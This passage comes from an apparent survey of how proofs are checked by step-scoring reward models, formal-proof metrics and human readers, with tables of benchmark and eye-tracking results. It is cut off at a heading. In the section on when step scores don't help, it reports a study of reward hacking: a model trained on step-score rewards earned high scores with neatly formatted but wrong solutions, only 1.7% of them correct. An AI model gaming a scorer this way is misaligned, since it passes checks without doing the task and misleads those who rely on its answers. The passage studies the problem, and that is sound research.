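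Neither merging study compared its method with splitting at line breaks. Hu and colleagues' baseline used PRM800K's existing steps, and Wang and colleagues ended steps at formulas or explicit step markers. Merging also gave the scorers more training examples, which may explain some of the gains. Once trained, both kinds of scorer still score one step at a time. The results therefore show that larger units can be useful in training, but they are weaker evidence on whether a checker should read in larger units.

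### How well scorers find the first error

ProcessBench is a set of mathematical solutions. For each one, a checker must identify the earliest error or say that there is none. As *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) explains, the score is the harmonic mean of the checker's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a checker that approves everything scores zero. *LSR-Ben* (2026) applies the same kind of test to logic and science.

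The table gives results that Zhang and colleagues published in November 2026. ProcessBench has four parts, and the last two columns cover one of the harder ones, Omni-MATH.

| Checker | Overall score | First error found (Omni-MATH) | Correct solutions accepted (Omni-MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | 31.5 | 14.2% | 73.0% |
| Llemma trained on PRM800K, 7B | 38.4 | 35.4% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math trained on PRM800K, 7B | 56.5 | 29.8% | 86.1% |
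| GenPRM, 7B | 74.3 | 68.8% | 79.7% |
| GPRM, 14B | 75.8 | 72.5% | 78.3% |
| o1-mini, a general reasoning model | 87.9 | 74.8% | 91.7% |

Both scorers trained on human labels beat Math-Shepherd, but they are 18 points apart, so the base model also matters a great deal. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* gives more direct evidence for the value of step labels. In its tests, a scorer trained on pseudo-labels did very badly on ProcessBench, and the best overall result came from a scorer with a lot of additional step labelling.

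The 5.4-point gain that Zhang and colleagues highlight is over R-PRM, an older scorer. Their lead over GenPRM is 1.5 points, and their 4B model only ties with GenPRM. OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model that was not built to score steps, is still well ahead of both. On Omni-MATH, o1-mini finds only slightly more of the errors than GPRM does, and most of its advantage comes from raising fewer false alarms.

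Long proofs are a harder test than solutions with a numerical answer. In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to find the first error in a proof or declare the proof correct. The model was exactly right on 72.3% of 350 olympiad problems and 75.0% of 200 university-level ones. Their own system, FaithSieve, uses the same model and scored 81.4% and 84.5%. It rewrites each step as smaller inferences, recording the current assumptions and what remains to be shown at each point. It then looks for the earliest suspicious inference and tests some of the claims in Lean.

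The small pieces matter because a powerful prover can miss a local mistake. If a proof goes from A to B and then from B to C, the prover may find its own route from A to C and fail to detect an error in the step from A to B. The improvement comes from the whole system, so it doesn't measure the effect of smaller steps alone. The results are for GPT-5.4, and stronger models have come out since.

Errors in the logs of AI agents appear harder to locate. On Agent Error Bench, which covers household tasks, web shopping and general research questions, the larger GPRM model found the earliest error 54% of the time, while GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt found it 28% of the time.

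### When step scores don't help

A scorer that helps choose among solutions may still give poor rewards for training. Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, report that they tried many kinds of step reward and found none effective. They divided solutions at sentences, line breaks and explicit step tags. They based rewards on another model's judgement, rules that checked intermediate values, and measures of the model's uncertainty, and tried several ways of combining step rewards with a reward for the final answer.

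This warning is useful but limited, because Liu and colleagues give no figures for these attempts and used only three small Qwen models on two artificial tasks. One task was to solve systems of equations hidden in statements about restaurant prices, and the other was to decide whether a conclusion followed from a chain of rules. Even when a step reward seemed plausible, it suited only one of the tasks. Putting a correct worked solution among the model's own attempts during training did help. On the restaurant task, this raised the 1.7B model's accuracy to 99.3%, while training on final answers alone had led it to answer "Unknown" every time.

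VeriGate uses step scores more selectively, only when all of a model's attempts at a problem fail. It builds on GRPO, a training method in which a model tries each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to compare, so the model gets no useful signal from that problem. Before training, a 1.5B model failed every attempt on 46% of the MATH problems. When some attempts succeed and others fail, VeriGate bases the reward on the final answers alone.

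The table shows the 1.5B model's accuracy averaged over the six test sets that Agrawal and colleagues used.

| Source of reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answers only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Final answers only (Dr. GRPO, an improved version) | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores, always used | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, used only when every attempt fails | 26.7% |
| Separate step scores, always used | 21.7% |
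| Separate step scores, used only when every attempt fails (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

The model did worse when training always used the step scores than when it used final answers alone. Using the step scores only in the all-failure cases gave a small improvement over final answers alone. Agrawal and colleagues describe the gain over GRPO as about 20%, which is an average of relative gains. The absolute gain is 3.0 points, more than two-thirds of it from one test set, and the lead over Dr. GRPO is only 1.2 points. For a 7B model, the gain over GRPO was 1.6 points.

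Step scores do harm when the model learns to get high scores without solving the problem. In one comparison, the model trained on products of step scores received an average of 0.51 from the scorer used in training, although only 1.7% of its answers were correct. Math-Shepherd, which was not used in that training, gave the same solutions 0.03. One high-scoring solution to a geometry problem had neatly numbered steps and a careful restatement of the question, but a basic error led to the wrong answer. VeriGate, which uses the scores more sparingly, produced solutions that got 0.20 and 0.14 from the two scorers, a smaller gap, but only 1.6% of its answers were correct. On problems this hard, using the scores more sparingly made them harder to exploit but did not make the model better at finding the answer.

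### Good steps for a scorer and for a person

The merging experiments offer some guidance for writers, although they tested scorers, not people. Training on pairs of steps helped a little, while training on groups of four sometimes did not. Hu and colleagues explain this by saying that neighbouring lines often repeat each other. If they are right, a writer can combine such lines without leaving a larger gap for the reader to fill. Under the earlier model of checking time, this saves the fixed time the reader would spend on each extra step. The case for combining two lines that each contain a real inference is much weaker.

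AdaptiveStep's divisions would suit a person less well than a trained scorer. A step can end in the middle of an expression, where a scorer can estimate the chance of reaching the right answer but a person has no complete claim to accept or reject. The model's uncertainty is also a poor guide to what a reader will find difficult. In AdaptiveStep's code data, 80% of the points where the model was uncertain were in comments, though comments made up only 19% of the text. Most of these comments described a plan for the lines that followed. A model may be uncertain about how to word a plan but highly confident when it writes "it follows that" before a claim that takes a page to prove.

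A scorer also receives the problem and all the earlier steps as input each time it judges a new step, while a person has to remember them or look back. A short step that combines a definition from page 3 with an inequality from page 11 may be no harder for the scorer than any other step, but a person may spend most of their checking time finding those two pages.

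## Lemmas, dependencies and what the reader must remember

The earlier model of checking time assigned every step the same fixed time, a, for finding what the step relies on and deciding whether to accept it. In a real argument this time varies. Glancing at the previous line takes a second, while finding a definition from thirty pages back can take longer than judging the step that uses it.

These links form a *dependency graph*. Each statement is a node, and an arrow runs from each premise to every statement it directly justifies. The arrows can't form a loop, because an argument that relies on its own conclusion is circular. The writer can usually choose among many orders for the text, since any order is logically acceptable if every statement comes after its premises.

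### Two orders for the same eight statements

Here is a small argument, with invented prices, that £30 is not enough to buy a coat.

| Statement | Premises |
|---|---|
| 1. The pen costs £2. | given |
| 2. The notebook costs £3 more than the pen. | given |
| 3. So the notebook costs £5. | 1, 2 |
| 4. The bag costs four times as much as the notebook. | given |
| 5. So the bag costs £20. | 3, 4 |
| 6. The coat costs £15 more than the bag. | given |
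| 7. So the coat costs £35. | 5, 6 |
| 8. So £30 is not enough to buy the coat. | 7 |

A reader has to remember a fact from the line where it appears until the last line that uses it. The writer could also list all four given facts before doing the arithmetic, which is equally valid but makes the reader keep more in mind.

| Order of statements | Facts still needed after each one | Most at once |
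|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 4, 6, 3, 5, 7, 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 4 |

The difference grows with the length of the argument. With 20 given facts in a chain like this one, the reader would still have to remember only two facts at once in the first order, but 20 in the second.

A reader with the text at hand can look back instead of remembering, but this takes extra time. One rough measure of that time is the total distance, in lines, between each premise and the statements that use it. This distance is 10 in the first order and 16 in the second. One advantage of listing the given facts first is that the reader knows where to find them.

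### Checking a step against its stated premises

If the writer marks which premises each step uses, a checker can judge the step against those premises alone. Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, proposed a format for this called Natural Program. A model first numbers the facts in the question, then begins each step with the numbers of the facts and earlier steps it uses. The checker sees only the new step and what it cites, so it can flag a conclusion that doesn't follow or a step that uses uncited information. Common knowledge, such as the number of days in November, needs no citation.

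The motivation was an experiment in which GPT-3.5-turbo judged whole solutions, 50 valid and 50 flawed from each of six datasets. With no worked examples in the prompt, it accepted at least 96% of the valid solutions in every dataset but caught at most 6% of the flawed ones. Its accuracy was about 50%, the same as approving everything. Ling and colleagues suspected that irrelevant premises were distracting the model, and reported that it judged short steps quite reliably when given only the necessary premises. Newer models are much better at judging whole proofs, so the failure rate is mainly of historical interest.

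Deciding how much to show the checker is harder when nobody has marked the premises. *Graph of Verification* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a choice, along with the size of the unit to check. The context can range from the direct premises alone to everything the checker has already approved, and the unit from a single calculation to a whole paragraph. A model checks premises before conclusions and stops at the first error.

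One experiment tested small units and minimal context on an artificial task. The task starts with a row of four-digit numbers and adds each neighbouring pair to make the next row, until one number is left. Eight starting numbers require 28 additions. Half of the examples had one wrong digit in one sum. Using the same scoring as ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-72B scored 49.5 on eight starting numbers when it read the whole calculation and 98.1 when it checked one addition at a time. With two starting numbers, which require only one addition, both methods scored about 99.

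This is close to the best possible case for small units, because each addition contains its own premises. The checker was given only a line like 4,210 + 1,305 = 5,515, so it could not have detected that someone had copied 4,210 wrongly from the row above. A checker of this kind verifies each step but misses errors in how results are carried from one step to the next.

For ordinary written solutions, Fang and colleagues checked one paragraph at a time, with all earlier approved paragraphs as context. They compared this with checking the whole solution at once and with PARC, an existing method that first asks a model to identify the minimal premises of each step. The table gives results for the MATH part of ProcessBench.

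| Checker | Method | Correct solutions accepted | First error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Whole solution | 63.8% | 23.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PARC | 45.6% | 41.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Graph of Verification | 80.7% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Whole solution | 91.9% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | PARC | 86.7% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Graph of Verification | 90.3% | 64.4% |

With the smaller model, the two methods that split the solution found about the same share of errors, but PARC rejected far more correct solutions. That would happen if the model often left a necessary premise off the list, since a sound step would then look unjustified. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context, because the methods differ in other ways too and the PARC figures come from published replies to reviewers rather than a new run.

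Splitting also made some checkers reject more correct solutions. On olympiad problems, Llama-3.3-70B with Graph of Verification found 57.0% of first errors, up from 30.9%, but accepted 64.6% of correct solutions, down from 90.0%.

Minimal context is therefore only as reliable as the list of premises. A writer knows, or should know, which earlier results a step uses and can easily record them. A checker who has to reconstruct the list may get it wrong.

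### Reordering formal proofs

Mizar is a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs, and its language resembles ordinary mathematical prose. Its users often have to read one another's proofs, and some have tried to make them easier to read by reordering the lines. *Improving legibility of natural deduction proofs is not trivial* (Pak, 2014) starts from the linguist Otto Behaghel's principle that ideas that belong together should be placed close together in the text. The aim is to order the lines so that as many steps as possible use the line just before them.

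Pak's example is a 17-line proof about the inverse of a product, and its lines can go in 359,598 orders. In the best orders, 12 steps use the line just before them, compared with only one in a deliberately poor order. Pak prints one of the best orders in full. In it, 10 of the 12 steps belong to two runs in which each line serves only to justify the next, so after each run the reader needs to remember only its last line.

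The trouble is that other reasonable measures favour different orders:

| What the writer minimises | Best value | Cost of achieving it |
|---|---|---|
| Total distance from premises to their uses | 38 lines | At least 4 labelled lines instead of 3 |
| Number of lines that need a label for later reference | 3 | Total distance of at least 41 |
| Longest single distance | 5 lines | Total distance of at least 39 and at least 6 labels |

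One order has both the smallest total distance and the most linked steps (12), but its longest single distance is 7 lines. No order is best on every measure, even for a proof this short.

Finding the best order is also hard in general. Pak proves that maximising the number of linked steps is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. The same is true of minimising the total or longest distance. This matters less in practice because a writer only needs a good order, not the best one. A more important gap is that Pak assumes that closeness helps readers but does not test this.

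### What a lemma saves

A lemma can help when many distant parts of an argument need the same fact, a case where reordering can't help much. It is an intermediate claim that the writer proves separately and then cites. Suppose a lemma takes ten minutes to check and each citation takes one minute, because the reader has to find the lemma and confirm that it applies. If the argument cites it four times, the reader spends 14 minutes instead of the 40 needed to check the same reasoning each time. If the argument cites it once, the reader spends 11 minutes instead of 10.

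Lemmas shorten an argument even more when they build on one another. If each of ten lemmas uses the previous one twice, a version without lemmas contains the first lemma's proof 512 times. Aryal (2026) recounts an extreme case in *Studying proof data with proof theory*. The logician Gerhard Gentzen showed in the 1930s that any proof in standard logic can be rewritten without lemmas, but in 1984 the philosopher George Boolos gave an inference whose proof takes a few pages with lemmas and would not fit in the physical universe without them.

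Aryal also uses an exact rule for when an intermediate claim makes a formal proof smaller. If the claim's own proof has size p and the argument uses the claim u times, then naming it saves space when

(u − 1)p > u + 1.

The left side is the size of the copies the writer avoids, and the right side is the overhead of naming and citing the claim. With two uses, the claim's proof must have size at least 4. With one use, the left side is zero, so naming the claim always makes the whole proof larger.

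By this rule, statements 3, 5 and 7 in the coat argument are waste, because the argument uses each only once. A writer could replace them with a single calculation, 4 × (2 + 3) + 15 = 35. But statement 3 lets the reader remember one fact instead of two, so it may be worth keeping. Pak makes a similar point about a Mizar tool that finds steps the computer doesn't need. Mizar's developers let the author decide whether to delete these steps, because some are crucial to a person trying to follow the idea.

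If no later line uses a claim, the claim adds only text. A claim used once also adds only text if it doesn't let the reader forget anything, for example when it restates an obvious equality just before the line that needs it.

### Intermediate claims in OpenAI's formal proofs

Aryal applied these measures to 96 randomly chosen projects from OpenAI's public library of formal proofs. Aryal compared them mainly with mathlib, the large Lean library that human contributors write and review. Because mathlib is unusually polished, the comparison also included two human research projects in Lean. The measurements cover about 26,000 OpenAI proofs and 143,000 from mathlib, all with at least ten steps.

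One measure compares each proof's size with and without its intermediate claims. The other, which Aryal calls realised compression, removes all the intermediate claims and looks for identical repeated pieces of reasoning. It then compares the space the author's claims save with the space that naming every worthwhile repeat would save.

| | mathlib | Human research projects | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
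| Proofs that are larger with their intermediate claims than without | 13% | 26% | 40% |
| Share of available compression realised | 73% | 61% | 31% |
| The same, for proofs that call no automation | 86% | 82% | 55% |

The last row matters because Lean users can call automatic routines to prove steps such as arithmetic. The routine writes its own detailed proof, often full of repetition, and no author can name a lemma inside it. Such routines appear in 21% of OpenAI's proofs and 4% of mathlib's, so the 31% makes the model's own choices look worse than they were. The fairer comparison is 55% with 86%, which is still a large gap.

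Intermediate claims make 40% of OpenAI's proofs larger, compared with 13% of mathlib's, mostly because more of OpenAI's proofs contain them (47%, against 17% of mathlib's). Among the proofs that contain one, 85% of OpenAI's and roughly three-quarters of mathlib's are larger as a result. Human authors also write most of their intermediate claims for a single use.

The proofs also waste little space. Aryal's averages imply that OpenAI's proofs are about 5% larger than they would be with the best choice among their existing claims, compared with about 1% for mathlib. Naming repeated pieces could have halved the size of only about 1% of OpenAI's proofs.

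Several first impressions did not survive Aryal's controls:

- OpenAI's proofs are longer than mathlib's, with a median of 27 steps per theorem against 18.5, but most of the difference comes from automation. The human research projects have a median of 29.
- OpenAI's proofs seemed to offer slightly more scope for saving space with the claims they already contain. Without automation, the difference was no longer statistically significant.
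- In the first 67 projects, OpenAI's separately stated lemmas seemed to save more space than mathlib's. With 94 projects, this difference was not significant either.
- A statistical model trained on mathlib found the steps in OpenAI's proofs no more surprising than mathlib's own. This was only because the superfluous claims are so predictable. Among proofs without any, OpenAI's were more surprising.

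The measure of compression also misses much of what mathematicians use lemmas for. It counts two pieces of reasoning as a repeat only if they are identical, whereas a typical lemma is a general statement that the author applies to several different cases. It also describes the full derivation that Lean's kernel checks rather than the text a person reads.

### Euclid's propositions, proved again

In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three models write ordinary-language proofs of all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, a Greek textbook that builds geometry and number theory from a short list of assumptions. For each proposition, the model could cite any earlier proposition and Euclid's definitions, postulates and common notions (general principles such as "the whole is greater than the part"), and it had to list everything it used. Li and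 colleagues compared these lists with the references in Thomas Heath's English translation.

An AI judge compared each proof's route with Heath's. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 18 proofs that the judge had classified as "different route" and agreed with every classification, though they considered four borderline.

| Author | Citations of definitions, postulates and common notions | Same route as Heath, different level of detail | Different route | Average length in words |
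|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heath | 13% | – | – | 314 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (three runs) | 40% | 68% | 27% | 568 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 87% | 7% | 702 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 63% | 35% | 375 |

Li and colleagues call the models' style "building from the ground up". In Proposition 5.18, for example, Heath's text cites three earlier theorems about proportion, while the AI proof starts from the definition of proportion. Where a model's proof took a different route from Heath's, about half of the citations found only in the model's proof were to results that Heath's relied on indirectly.

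The models still cited earlier theorems often. Opus made about 3,575 citations per run, of which 60%, or roughly 2,100, were to earlier propositions. Heath has 1,889 citations, of which 87%, or roughly 1,600, are to earlier propositions. Opus's percentage is lower because it cited foundations much more often. Some of these extra citations are probably due to the instructions, since the models had to list everything they used, while Heath leaves many definitions and common notions unmentioned. This fits the finding that most of the differences were in the level of detail.

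Asking GPT-6 Astra to rely on established propositions barely changed what it cited. Giving it a table of theorems from earlier books moved its citations slightly closer to Heath's, but 42–48% of its citations in these prompt tests were still to foundations.

The models also tended to cite propositions from further back in the book than Heath did. Li and colleagues expect this to make the proofs harder to read, for much the same reason that Pak tries to shorten distances. But distance within the *Elements* is a poor guide to effort. A reader who already knows that the whole is greater than the part doesn't have to look up that common notion, even hundreds of propositions later, while a less familiar theorem from the previous book could take much longer to find and apply.

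Neither Aryal nor Li and colleagues measured how long readers took to check the proofs or how many errors they missed. A proof made 5% larger by extra claims could be quicker to check than the compact version. A proof from definitions could suit a student who has forgotten the theorems Heath cites.

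## How people read and check proofs

Since the early 2000s, researchers in mathematics education have asked people to think aloud while checking proofs, recorded their eye movements and collected their verdicts. Most of these proofs were less than a page long, and many of the studies had only about ten participants.

### Students' verdicts

For *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) interviewed eight undergraduates who were a few weeks into a course on writing proofs. Each read four arguments for the theorem that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is too. Earlier students had written all four for a take-home test, and only one is a proof.

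| Argument | Is it a proof? | Students right at first | Students right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains many errors | No | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Shows that if n is not a multiple of 3, neither is n² | Yes | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Jumps from n·n = 3x to "3 divides n" | No | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Proves the converse | No | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

Only 15 of the students' 32 first verdicts were correct, which Selden and Selden compare to guessing. This is a little harsh, because nine of the other verdicts were "unsure", and the students were right in 15 of the 23 cases where they gave a definite answer. They were poor at rejecting flawed arguments, though, doing so only 10 times out of 24 at first and 18 times by the end.

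The interviewer, who also taught the students' course, never told them whether an argument was a proof, but did ask and answer questions, had them reread all four arguments, and eventually stopped accepting "unsure" as an answer. This let the students find many of the errors they had missed, though the study can't separate the effect of the questions from that of a second reading.

Most of the students' comments were about details. Five students objected to notation such as n² = 9n² in the first argument, and most spent a long time on a garbled line that made no difference to its conclusion. Only two recognised that the last argument proved the converse. These two were also the only ones who had proved the theorem themselves at the start of the interview.

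### How mathematicians fill gaps

In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) gave eight research mathematicians the same four arguments, followed by up to four harder ones. All the arguments were about number theory, which none of the mathematicians researched. Weber counted 225 times that a mathematician read an assertion that needed judging.

| Response | Number of assertions |
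|---|---|
| Accepted at once | 122 |
| Accepted after some thought | 77 |
| Rejected | 20 |
| Undecided | 6 |

The mathematicians fully proved only 15 of the 77 assertions that they had to think about. For 33 they found an informal reason, for 19 they relied on examples, and the other 10 explanations fitted no category. After trying only a = 2, one mathematician accepted that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 8 for every even a. The claim is true, and the mathematician may already have been fairly sure of it. In six cases a mathematician looked for a counterexample, failed to find one and moved on.

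These shortcuts save a lot of time, but they would be risky against a writer who wants to deceive. The expression n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it equals 41². A reader who tried a few small values would accept the false claim that it is always prime. But the mathematicians chose their examples deliberately. To check whether every whole number is a power of 2 times an odd number, one of them tried powers of 2, then odd numbers, then even numbers that are not powers of 2.

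Weber's counts also suggest that the effort of checking varies greatly from step to step. These readers passed more than half of the assertions without comment and had to work on about a third, whereas in the earlier model of checking time every step leaves out the same amount.

### Where readers look

Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, recorded the eye movements of 18 first-year undergraduates and 12 mathematicians as they judged six short arguments, four of them from Selden and Selden. Three of the six contained clear mistakes, and every mathematician rejected all three. The undergraduates rejected them 26 times out of 54, about the rate expected from guessing.

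Students and mathematicians did not differ significantly in how long they took, but students spent 55% of their reading time on formulae and mathematicians spent 45%. Both groups spent about six minutes in total on the formulae. The averages imply that mathematicians spent roughly seven minutes on the words, which contain most of the logic, and students spent roughly five.

Mathematicians also moved their eyes between lines more often, 79 times per proof compared with 53. Most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines. Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were looking for *warrants*, the reasons why one line follows from another. When the writer leaves a warrant out, the reader has to notice that the line needs one, work out what it is and judge whether it is valid.

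Inglis and Alcock tested this idea on a flawed proof that infinitely many primes have the form 4k + 1. The proof claims that any number leaving remainder 1 on division by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. This is false, because 9 = 3 × 3 and 3 leaves remainder 3. They counted how often each reader looked from a line to the previous one and back. On average, mathematicians did this 14.9 more times for lines that needed a warrant than for lines that did not, and students did it 5.0 more times.

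The result fits their explanation but is weaker evidence for it than it looks. They classified six lines of the proof as needing a warrant and two as not needing one. If the counts are totals, as they appear to be, and not averages per line, a reader who looked back equally often throughout the proof would still show a difference between the two kinds of line. The difference would be larger for a reader who looked back more often.

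### Whether experts skim first

Several of Weber's mathematicians said they first read through a proof to get the overall picture and then go back for the details. In Mejía-Ramos and Weber's 2014 survey of 118 mathematicians, 92% agreed that they commonly skim a proof in a respected journal before reading it line by line.

Eye movements recorded in the 2012 study suggest that the mathematicians did not skim the proofs first. A reader who skims should reach the last line early, but they first looked at it about halfway through their reading time, on average. One of them said afterwards that she would normally scan a proof first, although the recording showed that she had not.

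Weber and Mejía-Ramos replied in 2013 that averages hide differences between individual readings. They calculated that half of the mathematicians had finished a first read-through of one proof within 30% of their reading time. Inglis and Alcock (2013), in *Skimming*, answered that this analysis counted stray glances as reading. One mathematician glanced at the last line after 0.6% of the time, then moved steadily down the page and reached that line again at 51%. Inglis and Alcock judged from the full recordings that nobody had completed a read-through in much less than 30% of the time, which is slow for a skim.

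Both sides accepted that mathematicians might behave differently with longer texts, so Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, asked ten mathematicians each to read a research paper they already planned to read. The papers ran from 4 to 53 pages, and the readers took 17 to 65 minutes. Inglis and Alcock drew a smoothed curve of each reader's position over time. None of the ten curves entered the last third of the paper during the first third of the session, which was their criterion for a skim.

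This is good evidence against a long first pass but not against a quick one, because smoothing can hide a look ahead that lasts a minute or two. Five readers did have a few early fixations near the end, which Inglis and Alcock attributed to scrolling to the references. The readers also had to move through the paper one page at a time with the cursor keys, which makes skipping ahead less convenient than it is in print.

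The disagreement may also be partly about words, as Inglis and Alcock suggest that a mathematician might call an hour with a paper a skim. Greiffenhagen, writing in *Social Studies of Science*, contrasts refereeing with the way mathematicians read for their own research, when they look for useful passages instead of reading from start to finish. Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, found negligible differences in eye movements between readers told to check a proof and readers told to understand it, which counts against the idea that people skim when they want to understand a proof but not when they want to check it.

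A writer can't assume that readers have seen the end of a proof before they check the details. If the argument's structure affects how to read the early lines, the safest place to explain it is at the top.

### Why mathematicians disagree

Selden and Selden wrote that mathematicians show "remarkably uniform agreement" about which arguments are proofs. The 2012 eye-movement study found this agreement on the three arguments with clear mistakes but not on the other three. Mathematicians split 7 to 5 in favour of the argument Selden and Selden had judged to be the real proof, 7 to 5 against the one that jumps to "3 divides n", and 6 to 6 on a calculus argument that the integral of 1/x is ln(x) plus a constant.

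The calculus argument starts from the formula for integrating xᵏ, which works for every k except −1, and lets k approach −1. One mathematician objected that it lacked definitions of the exponential function and the logarithm, and thought the reasoning might be backwards under the usual definitions. Another said the argument was probably valid but had many hidden assumptions.

Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians about a short argument from undergraduate calculus and again found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Most of those who accepted the argument did not change their minds when told about a problem with it, which suggests that the mathematicians had different standards, not just that some had read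 more carefully.

Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, found more agreement among 94 mathematicians who judged five arguments. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but there was a strong consensus that the typical proofs were valid. The two results are compatible because a calculus argument with debatable gaps is not a typical proof. Together, the studies suggest that experts agree well on plain errors and ordinary proofs, and disagree mainly about how much a writer may leave out.

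A reader's verdict can also depend on who wrote the argument. Six of Weber's eight mathematicians said they would check a student's proof differently from a colleague's. Four of them said they would be quicker to assume a strange claim was wrong if it came from a student, and would work harder to find a justification if it came from a colleague. One explained that "there is something about trusting the source". In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, Davies, Miller and Infante (2021) also found that nine mathematicians had different expectations of arguments depending on whether the supposed author was a student or a mathematician.

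### Which gaps are acceptable

The argument that jumps from n·n = 3x to "3 divides n" shows that a gap can be acceptable to one reader and not to another. The jump follows immediately from the standard theorem that if a prime divides a product, it divides one of the factors. All eight of Weber's mathematicians knew this, but five rejected the argument, two accepted it and one would not decide, because they didn't know whether the students were allowed to use the theorem. One of the eight reasoned that the class could not have covered the theorem yet, since the exercise would then have been pointless.

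The philosopher Don Fallis argued in 2003 that mathematicians leave many gaps on purpose, because a proof with every inference written out would be impractically long. Some of these gaps are inferences that the author has never checked in detail. Line Edslev Andersen later interviewed mathematicians about refereeing and concluded in *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs* (2020) that referees limit how many gaps of certain kinds reach print.

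On one common view, a gap is acceptable if someone could in principle fill it with a formal derivation. Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, defends a precise version of this view against several criticisms, but adds that it depends on a particular account of how mathematicians judge proofs in practice, which evidence could challenge. Weber's observations are relevant because a reader who accepts a claim after testing a few numbers may believe that a derivation exists without any idea how it goes.

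A writer can usefully ask whether the intended reader can fill the gap. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests measuring how comprehensible a proof is by its size relative to a shared library of definitions and theorems. Anything already in the library doesn't count toward the proof's size. The argument about multiples of 3 is a complete two-line proof if the library includes the theorem about primes, but otherwise it is missing its main step.

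Letovsky's measure has the same limitation as the measures of compression in OpenAI's formal proofs. A short proof is easy only for someone who knows the library well. Letovsky's measure could at least be tested against readers' opinions. Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, asked 38 mathematicians to compare several proofs of one theorem and found very close agreement about which explained it best.

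In 2009, Marvin Schiller and Christoph Benzmüller described software that learned how detailed proof steps should be from examples that a human expert had judged too detailed, too coarse or about right. It then presented new proofs accordingly. Such a system can take account of whether the reader already knows the concepts in a step, so it may explain an inference in two lines for one student and omit it for another.

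### Changing the text or training the reader

Some writers have tried to serve both kinds of reader by arranging a proof in levels. Uri Leron proposed in 1983 that a proof should begin with a short overview of the main line of argument and leave the supporting details to lower levels. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport went further in *How to Write a Proof* (1995), with numbered steps that each have their own numbered proof. The odd-square theorem would look something like this:

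| Main step | Supporting steps |
|---|---|
| 1. n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1) for some whole number k. | 1.1. n = 2k + 1, because n is odd. 1.2. (2k + 1)² − 1 = 4k² + 4k. |
| 2. k(k + 1) is even. | 2.1. One of k and k + 1 is even. 2.2. An even number times a whole number is even. |
| 3. So 8 divides n² − 1. | 3.1. By 1 and 2, n² − 1 is 4 times an even number. |

An expert can read the left column and stop, while a student can look up whichever supporting steps are needed. Lamport's evidence that this helps people find errors is mostly personal. While preparing a class, Lamport expanded a half-page textbook proof to five pages before noticing that the proof was wrong. About twenty years later, Lamport reread the same proof, could see nothing wrong with it, and found the error again within minutes of starting to rewrite it in numbered steps. This shows that rewriting a proof in numbered steps can expose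 a mistake, but not that reading a proof already written that way would do the same.

Evan Fuller and colleagues tested Leron's format on students. Those who read structured proofs were better at identifying a summary of the main ideas, but did no better on other questions about the proof. Some disliked having to jump around the text to follow one line of reasoning. Pak tried to reduce this kind of jumping by keeping premises close to the steps that use them.

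Training the reader has worked better. In *self-explanation*, readers explain to themselves how each line follows and how it relates to what they already know. Inglis and Alcock cite a 1994 experiment in which school students who did this with a biology text learned more than students who read the text twice. With Mark Hodds, they later wrote a short booklet that teaches students to use the method on proofs. In three experiments published in 2014, students who had studied the booklet gave better explanations, moved their attention around the proof more and scored higher on comprehension tests. The advantage persisted in a later test.

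Explaining the proof to students did not work as well. Alcock developed *e-Proofs*, which add spoken commentary and animations to show how the lines of a proof are related. When Somali Roy, Alcock and Inglis tested them, students who studied an e-Proof did about as well immediately afterwards as students who read the plain text, but remembered less later. Their eye movements suggested that they made less effort when the commentary was not playing.

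These experiments measured how well students understood correct proofs, not how many errors they caught. A referee may not need to remember a proof after reaching a verdict. Supplying the missing warrants could still be worthwhile for that referee, who would then only have to judge them.

Inglis and Alcock conjectured in 2012, but did not test, that adding warrants to proofs could help weaker students and hinder stronger ones. Psychologists call this pattern the *expertise reversal effect*. An expert who would have supplied the reason instantly now has to read it, decide whether it contains anything new and find the main line of the argument again. In the earlier cost model, even a strong reader took twice as long when every inference had its own step. The conjecture fits the case for levels, which let the expert skip the extra reasons.

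### Referees and polished machine proofs

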